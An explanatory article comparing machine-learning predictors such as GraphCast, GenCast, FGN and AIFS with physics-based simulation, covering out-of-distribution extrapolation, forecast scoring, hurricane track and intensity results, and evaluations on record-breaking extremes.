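# Machine learning models that outperform physics-based prediction, and where they fail

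## Simulation and learned prediction: the basic ideas

Scientists have two broad ways of predicting what a physical system will do. A physics-based model is a program that numerically solves equations for how the system behaves, and running one is usually called simulation. A learned predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts from patterns in past data or simulation output. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs come close to known examples.

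Simulation long dominated weather forecasting, but learned predictors such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast now compete with it. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, did something comparable for protein structure prediction. In a 2025 SIAM News article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues counted GraphCast among several learned models that are faster and more accurate than traditional weather models. Researchers still disagree about how such predictors behave when conditions differ from those in the training data. A pendulum can illustrate most of the ideas in that dispute.

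### One pendulum, two predictions

Legaard, Schranz and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Neural Network-Based Models for Simulating Dynamical Systems*, use a pendulum as the running example of their survey. Two numbers describe its state at any moment: the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. For an ideal pendulum with an arm of length l, under gravity g, mechanics supplies the rates at which both change:

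$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\omega, \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta$$

These equations give only the rate of change at each instant. To make a forecast, a program starts from a measured state and advances it in small time steps. The simplest method, forward Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to the current state.

Suppose the arm is 1 metre long, the pendulum starts at rest at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. During the first step the angle stays at 0.5, because the velocity is still zero, while gravity changes the velocity to −0.47 radians per second. The second step changes the angle to 0.453 and the velocity to −0.94. The exact angle after 0.2 seconds is about 0.41, so with steps this long the simulation already lags behind the real motion. Shorter steps reduce the error but require more computation.

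A learned predictor needs no equation. It needs cases: many pairs of a state x and the state y that followed it. Training adjusts the weights of a function f to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the function's outputs lie from the recorded outcomes. A common choice is the mean squared error:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

Legaard and colleagues trained neural networks on 100 such pairs to predict a pendulum's motion, with starting angles and velocities between −1 and 1. They fed each output back in as the next input to forecast further ahead. Their simplest network followed the true motion for the first few steps and then quickly diverged, because errors in each prediction carry over into the next. Other learned predictors map an input directly to a final answer, without intermediate steps.

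When the training cases come from a simulation and the aim is to reproduce its output faster, the learned predictor is a surrogate.

### Leaving the training distribution

The training distribution is the range and mix of cases used to fit a model. A case unlike those is out of distribution. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, measured how prediction error grows on such cases for a pendulum. They trained an ordinary network on 1,000 states, with angle and velocity between −2 and 2, to predict how fast each was changing. Both rates were rescaled so that neither could exceed 1 in size. On new states from the same range, the typical error was 0.014, close to the noise they had added to the training data. It rose to 0.150 when the range extended to 3 and to 0.364 when it extended to 4. A second network, built from sines and multiplications, recovered the actual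 formula and had an error of 0.016 even in the widest test.

A case can be unfamiliar for at least three reasons. A known quantity can take a larger value than before, known parts can occur in a new combination, or the relations between causes and effects can change.

Energy is a convenient quantity for testing a model outside its training range. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, trained networks on pendulums with energies from 0.05 to 4 and tested them at 6 and 8, where the pendulum turns faster. A standard network had an error of about 0.00003 on new motions within the training range. At the higher energies its error reached 1.3, on a scale where 1 means errors about as large as the variation in the motion. Another network stayed accurate to better than one part in ten million. Its design already included the rule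 that kinetic energy grows with the square of momentum, so it did not have to extrapolate from slow pendulums to fast ones.

How an ordinary network behaves outside its training range depends on the type of network. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of simple ReLU networks, which are built from straight-line pieces, soon become straight lines beyond that range. The pull on a pendulum varies with the sine of its angle, so a straight-line prediction soon becomes inaccurate. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the proof does not automatically apply to networks with smooth components.

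Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that take images or text as input. Across eight datasets, predictions drifted toward a constant value as inputs became less like the training data. That value was close to the best single guess possible without seeing the input. The researchers describe this as cautious behaviour, which it can be for a classifier that is allowed to abstain. In a flood or storm forecaster it would be a serious fault, because forecasts would move toward ordinary conditions as events became more extreme. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

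A different difficulty arises when familiar conditions occur in new combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the example of testing a model on a small blue cube when that combination of size, colour and shape never occurred in training. Similarly, a pendulum's training data might include wide angles at low speed and narrow angles at high speed, but never a wide angle at high speed. For an ideal pendulum this should do little harm, because gravity's pull depends only on the angle, and a model that has learned the effects of angle and speed separately can combine them. When the effects interact, data on each one separately cannot determine the result without a further assumption about how they combine. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) surveys theoretical work on the structural conditions under which recombination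 succeeds.

Li and colleagues tested their networks on a favourable case, a chain of masses joined by springs, at total energies above the training range. Much of the novelty was in how familiar local stretches combined, although some springs also stretched further than in the training data. The network that added up local contributions had an error of 0.065, compared with 1.8 for the standard network.

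Replacing the pendulum's 1-metre arm with a 4-metre one changes the relation between angle and acceleration. The acceleration at every angle falls to a quarter of its former value. A predictor trained only on the short pendulum will be wrong in nearly every case, even if the angles and speeds are all similar to those in its training data. Machine-learning researchers call this concept shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) contrasts it with covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then given cartoons.

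A regime is a set of conditions under which the same relations between causes and effects hold. Even an unaltered pendulum has more than one regime if the cause is the strength of a push and the effect is the height of the swing. Up to a certain energy, a harder push produces a higher swing. Beyond that energy, the pendulum goes over the top, and a harder push only makes it turn faster. *LEON* (2026) uses a pendulum with this kind of threshold to test predictions beyond low-energy training states. The underlying equation is the same on both sides, so an unaltered simulation can predict the motion beyond the threshold, while a formula fitted to the heights of past swings cannot. If the arm is swapped for one of a different length, the simulation also fails unless someone enters the new length.

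Sun and colleagues note that low pressure is closely linked to strong wind in the tropics, but that other influences weaken the link in the middle latitudes. A wind estimate based on the relationship in one region can therefore be wrong in another.

In real data, these kinds of novelty are hard to tell apart. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, the usual measure of change in the relation between inputs and outcomes becomes ill-defined and cannot be estimated from the data, because there are no earlier outcomes at those inputs to compare with. So when a predictor fails on an unprecedented heatwave, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether the heat was merely greater or the atmosphere was behaving differently.

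### Where simulations go wrong

Errors in a physics-based model affect every forecast it makes. For example, the ideal pendulum model leaves out friction at the pivot and bending of the arm. An engineer can add both, but Legaard and colleagues warn that adding such effects takes time and does not guarantee that the model includes all of them.

Such omissions can worsen predictions on real equipment, because built-in physics helps extrapolation to the extent that it is right for the system being modeled. In *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (2021), networks structured by the laws of mechanics did better in simulation, but on a physical machine a plain network followed the intended motion more closely because it could represent effects missing from the equations. *Physics-informed Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamics in Real Physical Systems* (2024)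 reports that a network trained to obey the pendulum equation extrapolated well for a simulated pendulum. For a real pendulum, it only hypothesizes that a more accurate equation would work as well. Martius and Lampert found a related limit when they mounted their pendulum on a moving cart. The true formula then involved division, which their equation-finding network could not express, and its error far from the training data was 0.180, only slightly below the ordinary network's 0.195.

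Larger simulations must also work on a grid. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and computes one set of values for each. A grid spacing of a quarter of a degree is about 28 kilometres at the equator, so a single thundercloud can fit between neighbouring points. The model cannot compute the cloud itself, so it uses an approximate formula for the cloud's average effect on the box. Modellers tune such formulas partly against observations, so even a physics-based model involves some fitting to past conditions.

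The resulting forecasts can err in a consistent direction. For 2022, HRES, the single high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), predicted record heat about one and a half times as often as it occurred (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*).

### Scoring a forecast

A deterministic forecast gives one value for each quantity, such as 25 °C at noon tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, often as a set of possible outcomes called an ensemble. Forecasters need ensembles because the atmosphere is chaotic. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) explains that small differences in the starting state can grow into widely different weather. Forecasters run the model many times, from slightly altered starting states or with randomness inside the model,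 to see how far the possible outcomes spread.

The usual score for a deterministic forecast is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If forecasts on three days are off by 1, 2 and 5 degrees, the squares are 1, 4 and 25, their average is 10, and the RMSE is about 3.2 degrees. This is higher than the average miss of about 2.7 degrees because squaring gives the largest miss extra weight.

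Squaring the error also affects what a predictor learns to forecast. Biegert and colleagues point out that the mean of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error. If tomorrow's wind is equally likely to be 10 or 30 metres per second, the best forecast by this measure is 20, even though that speed will not occur. Training on squared error pushes learned predictors toward such middle values, while a physics-based run produces one possible version of the weather, including any storms.

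For ensembles the standard score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the outcome; lower is better. For an ensemble of N members x₁ to x_N and an outcome y, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome. The second adds up the distances between members, counting each pair once. Subtracting it keeps an ensemble from being penalized simply for having a spread among its members. With a single member, the second term is zero and the score equals the absolute error.

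If three members forecast 21, 24 and 30 °C and the temperature turns out to be 27 °C, their errors are 6, 3 and 3 degrees, an average of 4. The gaps between pairs of forecasts are 3, 6 and 9 degrees, which add up to 18. Dividing 18 by 3², or 9, gives 2. The CRPS is 4 − 2 = 2 degrees.

A more confident ensemble of 24, 25 and 26 °C also has a mean of 25 °C, so any score based on the mean alone is the same for both ensembles.

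| Ensemble | Outcome 27 °C: error of the mean | Outcome 27 °C: CRPS | Outcome 30 °C: error of the mean | Outcome 30 °C: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 24, 30 | 2 | 2.00 | 5 | 3.00 |
| 24, 25, 26 | 2 | 1.56 | 5 | 4.56 |

The confident ensemble scores slightly better when the day is close to what it forecast and much worse when the day is hot. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which presents a learned weather model, uses CRPS because the error of the ensemble mean does not show how well the ensemble captures the probabilities.

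Small ensembles can also be scored with a "fair" version of the formula, which divides the sum of the gaps by N(N − 1) instead of N² to remove a bias tied to the number of members. It would lower the first score in the example from 2 to 1. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair version to compare ensembles of different sizes. *GenCast* (2023), which describes another learned weather model, uses the traditional version because the model's ensembles reuse a limited set of starting states, which the fair formula would not account for. Published values are comparable only when both studies used the same formula.

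### What "outperforms" can mean

A claim that a learned predictor outperforms a physics-based model may refer to accuracy, speed or the amount of computation used. Accuracy depends on the measure and on the quantities, places and lead times being predicted. Biegert and colleagues show that the ranking of weather models on record-breaking events changes with the measure. Speed is the time needed to produce one forecast. The computation used includes what each forecast requires, and a full account would add what was needed to train the model and to produce the training data, often by simulation. A surrogate that is slightly less accurate than the simulation it imitates may still be a good choice for an engineer with ten thousand designs to screen, because it can be faster and require less computation.

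### The question of foresight

The record of these predictors also bears on whether an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe would predict well enough to avoid causing one by accident. A future system might be able to act on a scale where a mistake would be catastrophic, for example by releasing a new organism or altering the climate. Even a system that would avoid any disaster it foresaw might fail to foresee one, because its actions could have unprecedented consequences. Predicting those would mean working outside the training distribution, possibly in a new regime.

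## How learned weather models work and how far they lead

Weather is a good test of prediction because forecasts can be checked within days. Machine learning models now outperform physics-based models on most standard measures of everyday weather. They also predict hurricane tracks very well, but some have badly underestimated the storms' strength.

### GraphCast, step by step

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) represents the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 grid points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart in latitude and longitude. Five of the numbers describe surface conditions, such as temperature and pressure, and the rest give six quantities, including wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. The model uses the current global state and the one from six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead.

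The calculation has three stages. The first, encoding, transfers the grid values to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. To build the mesh, the researchers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. They divided every triangle into four and moved the new corners out onto the sphere, and they did this six times in total. There are about 25 grid points for each mesh point, so each mesh point holds a list of numbers that summarises the weather around it.

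The second stage is message passing. For each connection between two mesh points, a small neural network computes a message from the numbers at both ends. Each point then combines its incoming messages and updates its numbers. GraphCast does this 16 times. The shortest connections are roughly 100 kilometres long, so they alone could carry information only about 2,000 kilometres in 16 rounds. The mesh therefore also keeps the connections from every coarser version, including the edges of the original icosahedron, which are about 7,000 kilometres long. This lets distant parts of the atmosphere affect each other within a few rounds.

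In the last stage, decoding, the network converts the mesh values into changes to the values on the grid. The program adds these changes to the current state, much as the pendulum simulation added a change in angle at every step, and feeds the new state back in as input. Forty repetitions give a ten-day forecast.

Lam and colleagues developed the model on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, a European reconstruction of past global weather. The loss was the mean squared error, weighted by atmospheric level. At first the loss covered a single six-hour step. The researchers gradually extended it to 12 steps, or three days, to also penalize errors that build up as the model runs on its own output. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips. The finished model produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip, compared with about an hour for HRES.

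The main test used weather from 2018 and covered 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of quantity and level at 20 lead times. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets on which HRES did better were in the stratosphere, which the training loss weighted least. When the top two levels were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. Its error for the large-scale pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere was about 7 to 14% lower than that of HRES.

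Blurring could have explained part of this lead, because forecasts that lie between the possible outcomes have lower squared error on average. To check, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the lowest error. GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0% of targets, so most of its lead did not come from blurring. The comparison left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases.

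Lam and colleagues also found that retraining on more recent years improved forecasts for 2021. They suggest the newer data captured recent weather trends. The version trained only on data up to 2017 was still competitive with HRES in 2021.

### From one forecast to many

GraphCast gives a single forecast, but running it from many slightly altered starting states can produce an ensemble. *GenCast* reports that this ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble on only 27% of targets. The GraphCast ensemble was also consistently overconfident, even after the researchers added extra disturbances to the starting states to increase its spread.

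GenCast, another DeepMind model, builds randomness into every 12-hour step of its forecast using diffusion, a method also common in image generators. A neural network starts with random noise and refines it repeatedly, using the two most recent weather states as a guide, until it becomes a plausible change in the weather over those 12 hours. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast, and each one has the sharp detail of real weather.

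A model trained to predict averages can underestimate wind speed when the wind's direction is uncertain. If the wind at some place is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the east or from the west, the two winds average to zero and the model would forecast calm. GraphCast has a large bias toward weak winds for this reason, while GenCast has very little.

GenCast was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and tested on 2019. With 50 forecasts in each ensemble, it had a significantly better CRPS than the physics-based IFS ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. It also had a significantly better ensemble-mean RMSE on 82% of targets, so most of its advantage held under both measures.

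Diffusion is slow because the network has to run many times for each forecast step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster DeepMind model called FGN, the design behind Google's WeatherNext 2. FGN runs its network once per step. A list of 32 random numbers is fed into the network's layers and slightly alters their calculations, much as small changes to the weights would. Each new list produces another possible forecast. The researchers also trained four separate networks and took a quarter of the ensemble from each, to allow for uncertainty about the model itself.

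They trained FGN directly on the fair version of CRPS. During training the model makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each outcome y, and the loss at each place is

$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

If the wind is again equally likely to be 10 or 30 metres per second, a model that always forecasts 20 is wrong by 10 every time. Its two forecasts are always the same, so its loss is 10. A model that picks 10 or 30 at random for each forecast is also wrong by 10 on average, but its two forecasts differ by 10 on average. Subtracting half of that difference from the error gives an expected loss of 5. Unlike squared error, this loss therefore favours forecasts of winds that could occur.

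The loss scores each place separately, so a model could in principle score well while producing maps in which neighbouring places do not fit together. FGN's maps were mostly coherent, and it beat GenCast by 8.7% on average when Alet and colleagues scored regional averages. Their tentative explanation for the coherence is that only 32 random numbers control all the variation in some 87 million output values, which forces different places to vary together. However, some humidity forecasts contained faint honeycomb patterns in the shape of the mesh, and the team had to replace one of the networks during development because it produced unstable forecasts.

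In tests on data from 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. It produced a 15-day forecast eight times as fast, although its networks were larger. Alet and colleagues started both models from data that, unlike ERA5, is available to forecasters in real time, so their test was closer to everyday use than the earlier tests.

### The physics-based starting point

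All three models start from an analysis, an estimate of the weather across the globe at one moment. Observations from weather stations, satellites and other instruments leave gaps, so forecasting centres combine them with a recent forecast from a physics-based model. ERA5 is a long series of such analyses, made with the ECMWF model that was in use in 2016. Physics-based simulation therefore supplied much of the training data for GraphCast, GenCast and FGN, and still supplies their starting states. Their advantage is in predicting the weather that follows an analysis. Lam and colleagues themselves warn against treating GraphCast as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

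Because of this dependence, any bias in the analysis carries over into the forecast. *WeatherNext 3* describes a newer Google model meant to reduce this problem. Google announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). The model uses the latest images from geostationary satellites, so it can start a new forecast every hour. Its training targets include weather station measurements and satellite estimates of rain. These observations make the model less dependent on physics-based analyses, although nothing in its published summary indicates that it does without them. ECMWF is also working on learned models driven by observations, as described in its winter newsletter (ECMWF, 2026).

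DeepMind claims that WeatherNext 3 makes rain and snow forecasts up to 50% more accurate, according to Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts* (2026). Insider.gr's *Google* reports that the model ranked first on Operational WeatherBench, ahead of physics-based forecasts from ECMWF and the US National Weather Service. The start-up Brightband runs that comparison, which covers measures such as temperature, wind speed and humidity. The rain claim is more interesting because the main GraphCast and GenCast results left rain out, but the figure is DeepMind's own.

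### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using learned models in its daily work in 2025. One was a DeepMind ensemble based on FGN, as CIRA (2026), a weather research institute at Colorado State University, confirms. After each season NHC compares the forecasts with the best available reconstruction of every storm. It reports their skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline:

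$$\text{skill}=100\times\frac{e_{\text{baseline}}-e_{\text{forecast}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline for track forecasts uses only the typical behaviour of past storms and the current storm's recent motion. If the baseline misses by 200 kilometres and a forecast misses by 60, the forecast has a skill of 70%.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that the mean of DeepMind's ensemble slightly outperformed NHC's official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the 2025 Atlantic season. In the eastern North Pacific, it beat the official forecasts from 48 to 120 hours, even though they were the most accurate on record at most of those lead times. ECMWF's physics-based model ranked in the middle of the models compared in the Atlantic up to 72 hours, but its skill was close to DeepMind's at four and five days. The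 Atlantic sample was fairly small, since the season had 13 named storms and the comparison omits the first two because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions while writing the official forecast, so the two are not independent. About three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica at Category 5, the highest category, the DeepMind model made forecasters unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). Both NHC's science officer and a DeepMind representative cautioned against judging the model by one storm.

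The lead looks much larger against the main US physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS). Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. DeepMind's average track error at five days was 165 nautical miles (about 305 kilometres), compared with 360 (about 665 kilometres) for the GFS. But the GFS was having its worst hurricane season in more than two decades, as Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) points out, so ECMWF's model is the better measure of what physics-based forecasting can do. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic errors by roughly 20 to 30% at lead times of four to seven days.

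Tests on more storms also favour the learned models. DeepMind evaluated a version called WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 to 2025 and found that it gained an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, an independent study by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), found that FGN located about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 more accurately than the IFS ensemble did.

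DeepMind's lead over the official track forecasts grew in 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures, from former NHC branch chief James Franklin, are provisional and include few strong Atlantic storms. The Atlantic had 10 named storms and one hurricane in the whole season, compared with 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific, according to WPTV's *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane* (2026). NHC published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so its final figures for 2026 may not appear until spring 2027.

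Forecasters need consistency between runs as well as a low average error. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors overall, but they jumped from one run to the next. Franklin, quoted by Local 10, thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. An early, steady forecast matters to officials who have to decide on an evacuation days ahead. NHC has responded by blending the models. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts its specialists consult.

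### Storm strength and the AIFS error

ECMWF runs a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based one. Like GraphCast, AIFS predicts six hours ahead from two earlier states. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a version that also predicts waves and conditions at the ocean surface. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* (2026). It also added wave forecasts from the AIFS ensemble that day, according to an ECMWF technical notice.

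In 2025 AIFS predicted hurricane tracks across the Atlantic and Pacific more accurately than NHC's official forecast, but Local 10 reports that it had no skill in predicting intensity. *AIFS-TC* (2026) reports that, across 70 storms from that year, AIFS missed the maximum wind speed by an average of 28.9 knots, or about 54 kilometres per hour. Its average bias was −28.8 knots, so nearly all of the error came from forecasts that were too weak.

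A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which a quarter-degree grid represents well. The grid can barely represent the small ring around the centre where the strongest winds blow. Coarse grids also limit physics-based models. Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no intensity skill in 2025 either, so AIFS's failure cannot be explained simply by its being a learned model.

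Multi-step training made the error worse, however. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of a learned model. One was trained like the operational AIFS, with a final stage that scored its forecasts over several steps in a row. It tracked storms well but made them far too weak. A version without the multi-step scoring kept most of the track accuracy and predicted intensity about as well as the physics-based model, or better beyond 36 hours. Lam and colleagues had seen a related effect in GraphCast, whose forecasts became blurrier when training covered more steps. Errors in a storm's predicted position grow with time, and a model trained on squared error can reduce its penalty by spreading the storm out.

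DeepMind's hurricane model was also trained on records of past storms' intensities, so it did not have to infer peak winds from coarse maps alone. Kate Musgrave, a CIRA scientist interviewed in KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), credits these records for its success. In the Atlantic, its intensity forecasts were about as good as NHC's official ones in 2025 and, according to provisional figures, in 2026. But in the eastern North Pacific in 2025, specialised physics-based hurricane models did better beyond 48 hours, and through early September 2026 the best intensity forecasts came from an NHC method that blends several models and corrects their biases.

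On 3 August 2026 Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, announced a remedy for AIFS. It leaves the weather model as it is and adjusts the predicted storm intensity afterwards. Applied to storms from 2025, it brought AIFS almost level with Google's model:

| Average error, 70 storms in 2025 | Maximum wind (knots) | Central pressure (millibars) |
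|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 28.9 | 11.6 |
| AIFS with correction | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Google's model | 10.2 | 7.8 |

The remaining differences between the corrected AIFS and Google's model are not statistically significant. The simple correction may have worked so well partly because the error runs consistently in one direction, which makes it easier to remove than one that varies from storm to storm. But the published gain comes from a past season, and the correction applies only to the single AIFS forecast. The AIFS ensemble, which hurricane forecasters rely on more, ran uncorrected throughout the 2026 season.

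## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A hurricane season has a few dozen storms at most, so intensity errors like those of AIFS are measured on small samples. Heat, cold and wind records are far more common, because every place has a separate record for each month of the year. They provide a large sample for testing how models handle weather more extreme than anything the same place experienced during the training years. Several groups ran such tests in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

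### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with three deterministic learned models: GraphCast, Huawei Cloud's Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai. Earlier studies of single events had given mixed results. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

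The researchers took their records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. The heat record for a grid point s in calendar month m is the highest temperature x at that point in any of those months:

$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\,\in\,m,\ 1979\text{–}2017} x_{s,t}$$

Cold records use the lowest temperature, and wind records use the highest wind speed. Any value beyond the old record counted. The main test covered land outside Antarctica at midnight and noon UTC in 2020. It contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid point at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records. Only about one in 1,100 cases was a heat record.

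Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The result was the same for 2018 and when the researchers kept only the most extreme record of each month at each grid point.

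The learned models also generally forecast temperatures that were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES underpredicted heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues compare the learned models' behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They consider this strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation, and they expect probabilistic models trained on the same data to have a similar problem.

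Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved, pointed out that the three learned models belong to an older generation.

### What squared error teaches a model

GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, which favours forecasts of the mean of the possible outcomes. To see why, let Y be the uncertain outcome, μ its mean given everything known when the forecast is made, and x the forecast. The expected squared error is

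$$E\left[(x-Y)^2\right]=(x-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The forecast does not affect the second term, the variance of the outcome. The first term is zero when x equals μ, the conditional mean.

Suppose tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 44 °C and a 90% chance of reaching 38 °C, in a place where the record is 42 °C. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional mean, 0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 38 = 38.6 °C. Its expected squared error is 3.24, compared with 3.6 for a forecast of 38 °C and 32.4 for a forecast of 44 °C. A model trained on squared error that captures these odds exactly will therefore forecast 38.6 °C every time and never predict a record. With the same two possible temperatures, it would forecast above 42 °C only if the chance of 44 °C were more than two in three. A model trained on absolute error would forecast the median instead, which here is 38 °C.

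On one such day in ten, the temperature reaches 44 °C and the forecast is 5.4 degrees too low. Anyone who looked only at those days would conclude that the model has a large cold bias, even though its forecast had the lowest possible expected squared error.

The underprediction should also grow with the margin of the record, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out. A formula from Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, shows why. They consider an outcome with mean 0 and variance 1, made up of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both with bell-shaped distributions. If the unpredictable part has variance σ², then the perfect forecasts that precede an outcome of y have an average of

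$$(1-\sigma^2)\,y$$

The average shortfall is σ²y, which is proportional to y. If half of the variance is unpredictable (σ² = 0.5), forecasts average 1 when the outcome is 2, and 2 when the outcome is 4. The nearly linear bias that Zhang and colleagues found can therefore arise without a cap. But the shortfall should be small when σ² is small, so this explanation is weaker for forecasts one or two days ahead, where HRES had its largest advantage.

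The conditional mean also cannot by itself explain why HRES did better. A physics-based run might forecast 44 °C one time in ten and 38 °C otherwise, in line with the true odds. On days that reach 44 °C, it would be right one time in ten and 6 degrees too low otherwise. Its mean squared error on those days would be 32.4, compared with 29.2 for a constant forecast of 38.6 °C. The single run can have the lower error on record days only if it has better information about which days will be hot or predicts extreme heat too often.

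### The forecaster's dilemma

A forecaster who always predicts 44 °C in this example has no error on the record days. The mean squared error over all days is 32.4, ten times that of the best forecast, but this doesn't show up in an evaluation restricted to record days. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster scores best by always predicting disaster, which Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

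A simulation of 10,000 cases demonstrated the effect. One forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that forecaster's prediction.

| Mean squared error | All cases | Cases with the top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist forecast | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The same thing happens outside meteorology. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop manager who checks the sales forecast only on days when strawberries sell out by midday. Even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low on those days.

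One way to avoid the problem is to select cases by what the model forecast instead of by what happened. Zhang and colleagues checked their result this way, using the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the lower error, even though operational GraphCast had been trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year.

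Their second check used precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. A model that predicts records too often gains recall but loses precision. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for heat, cold and wind. This result is harder to dismiss as an effect of selecting only record days.

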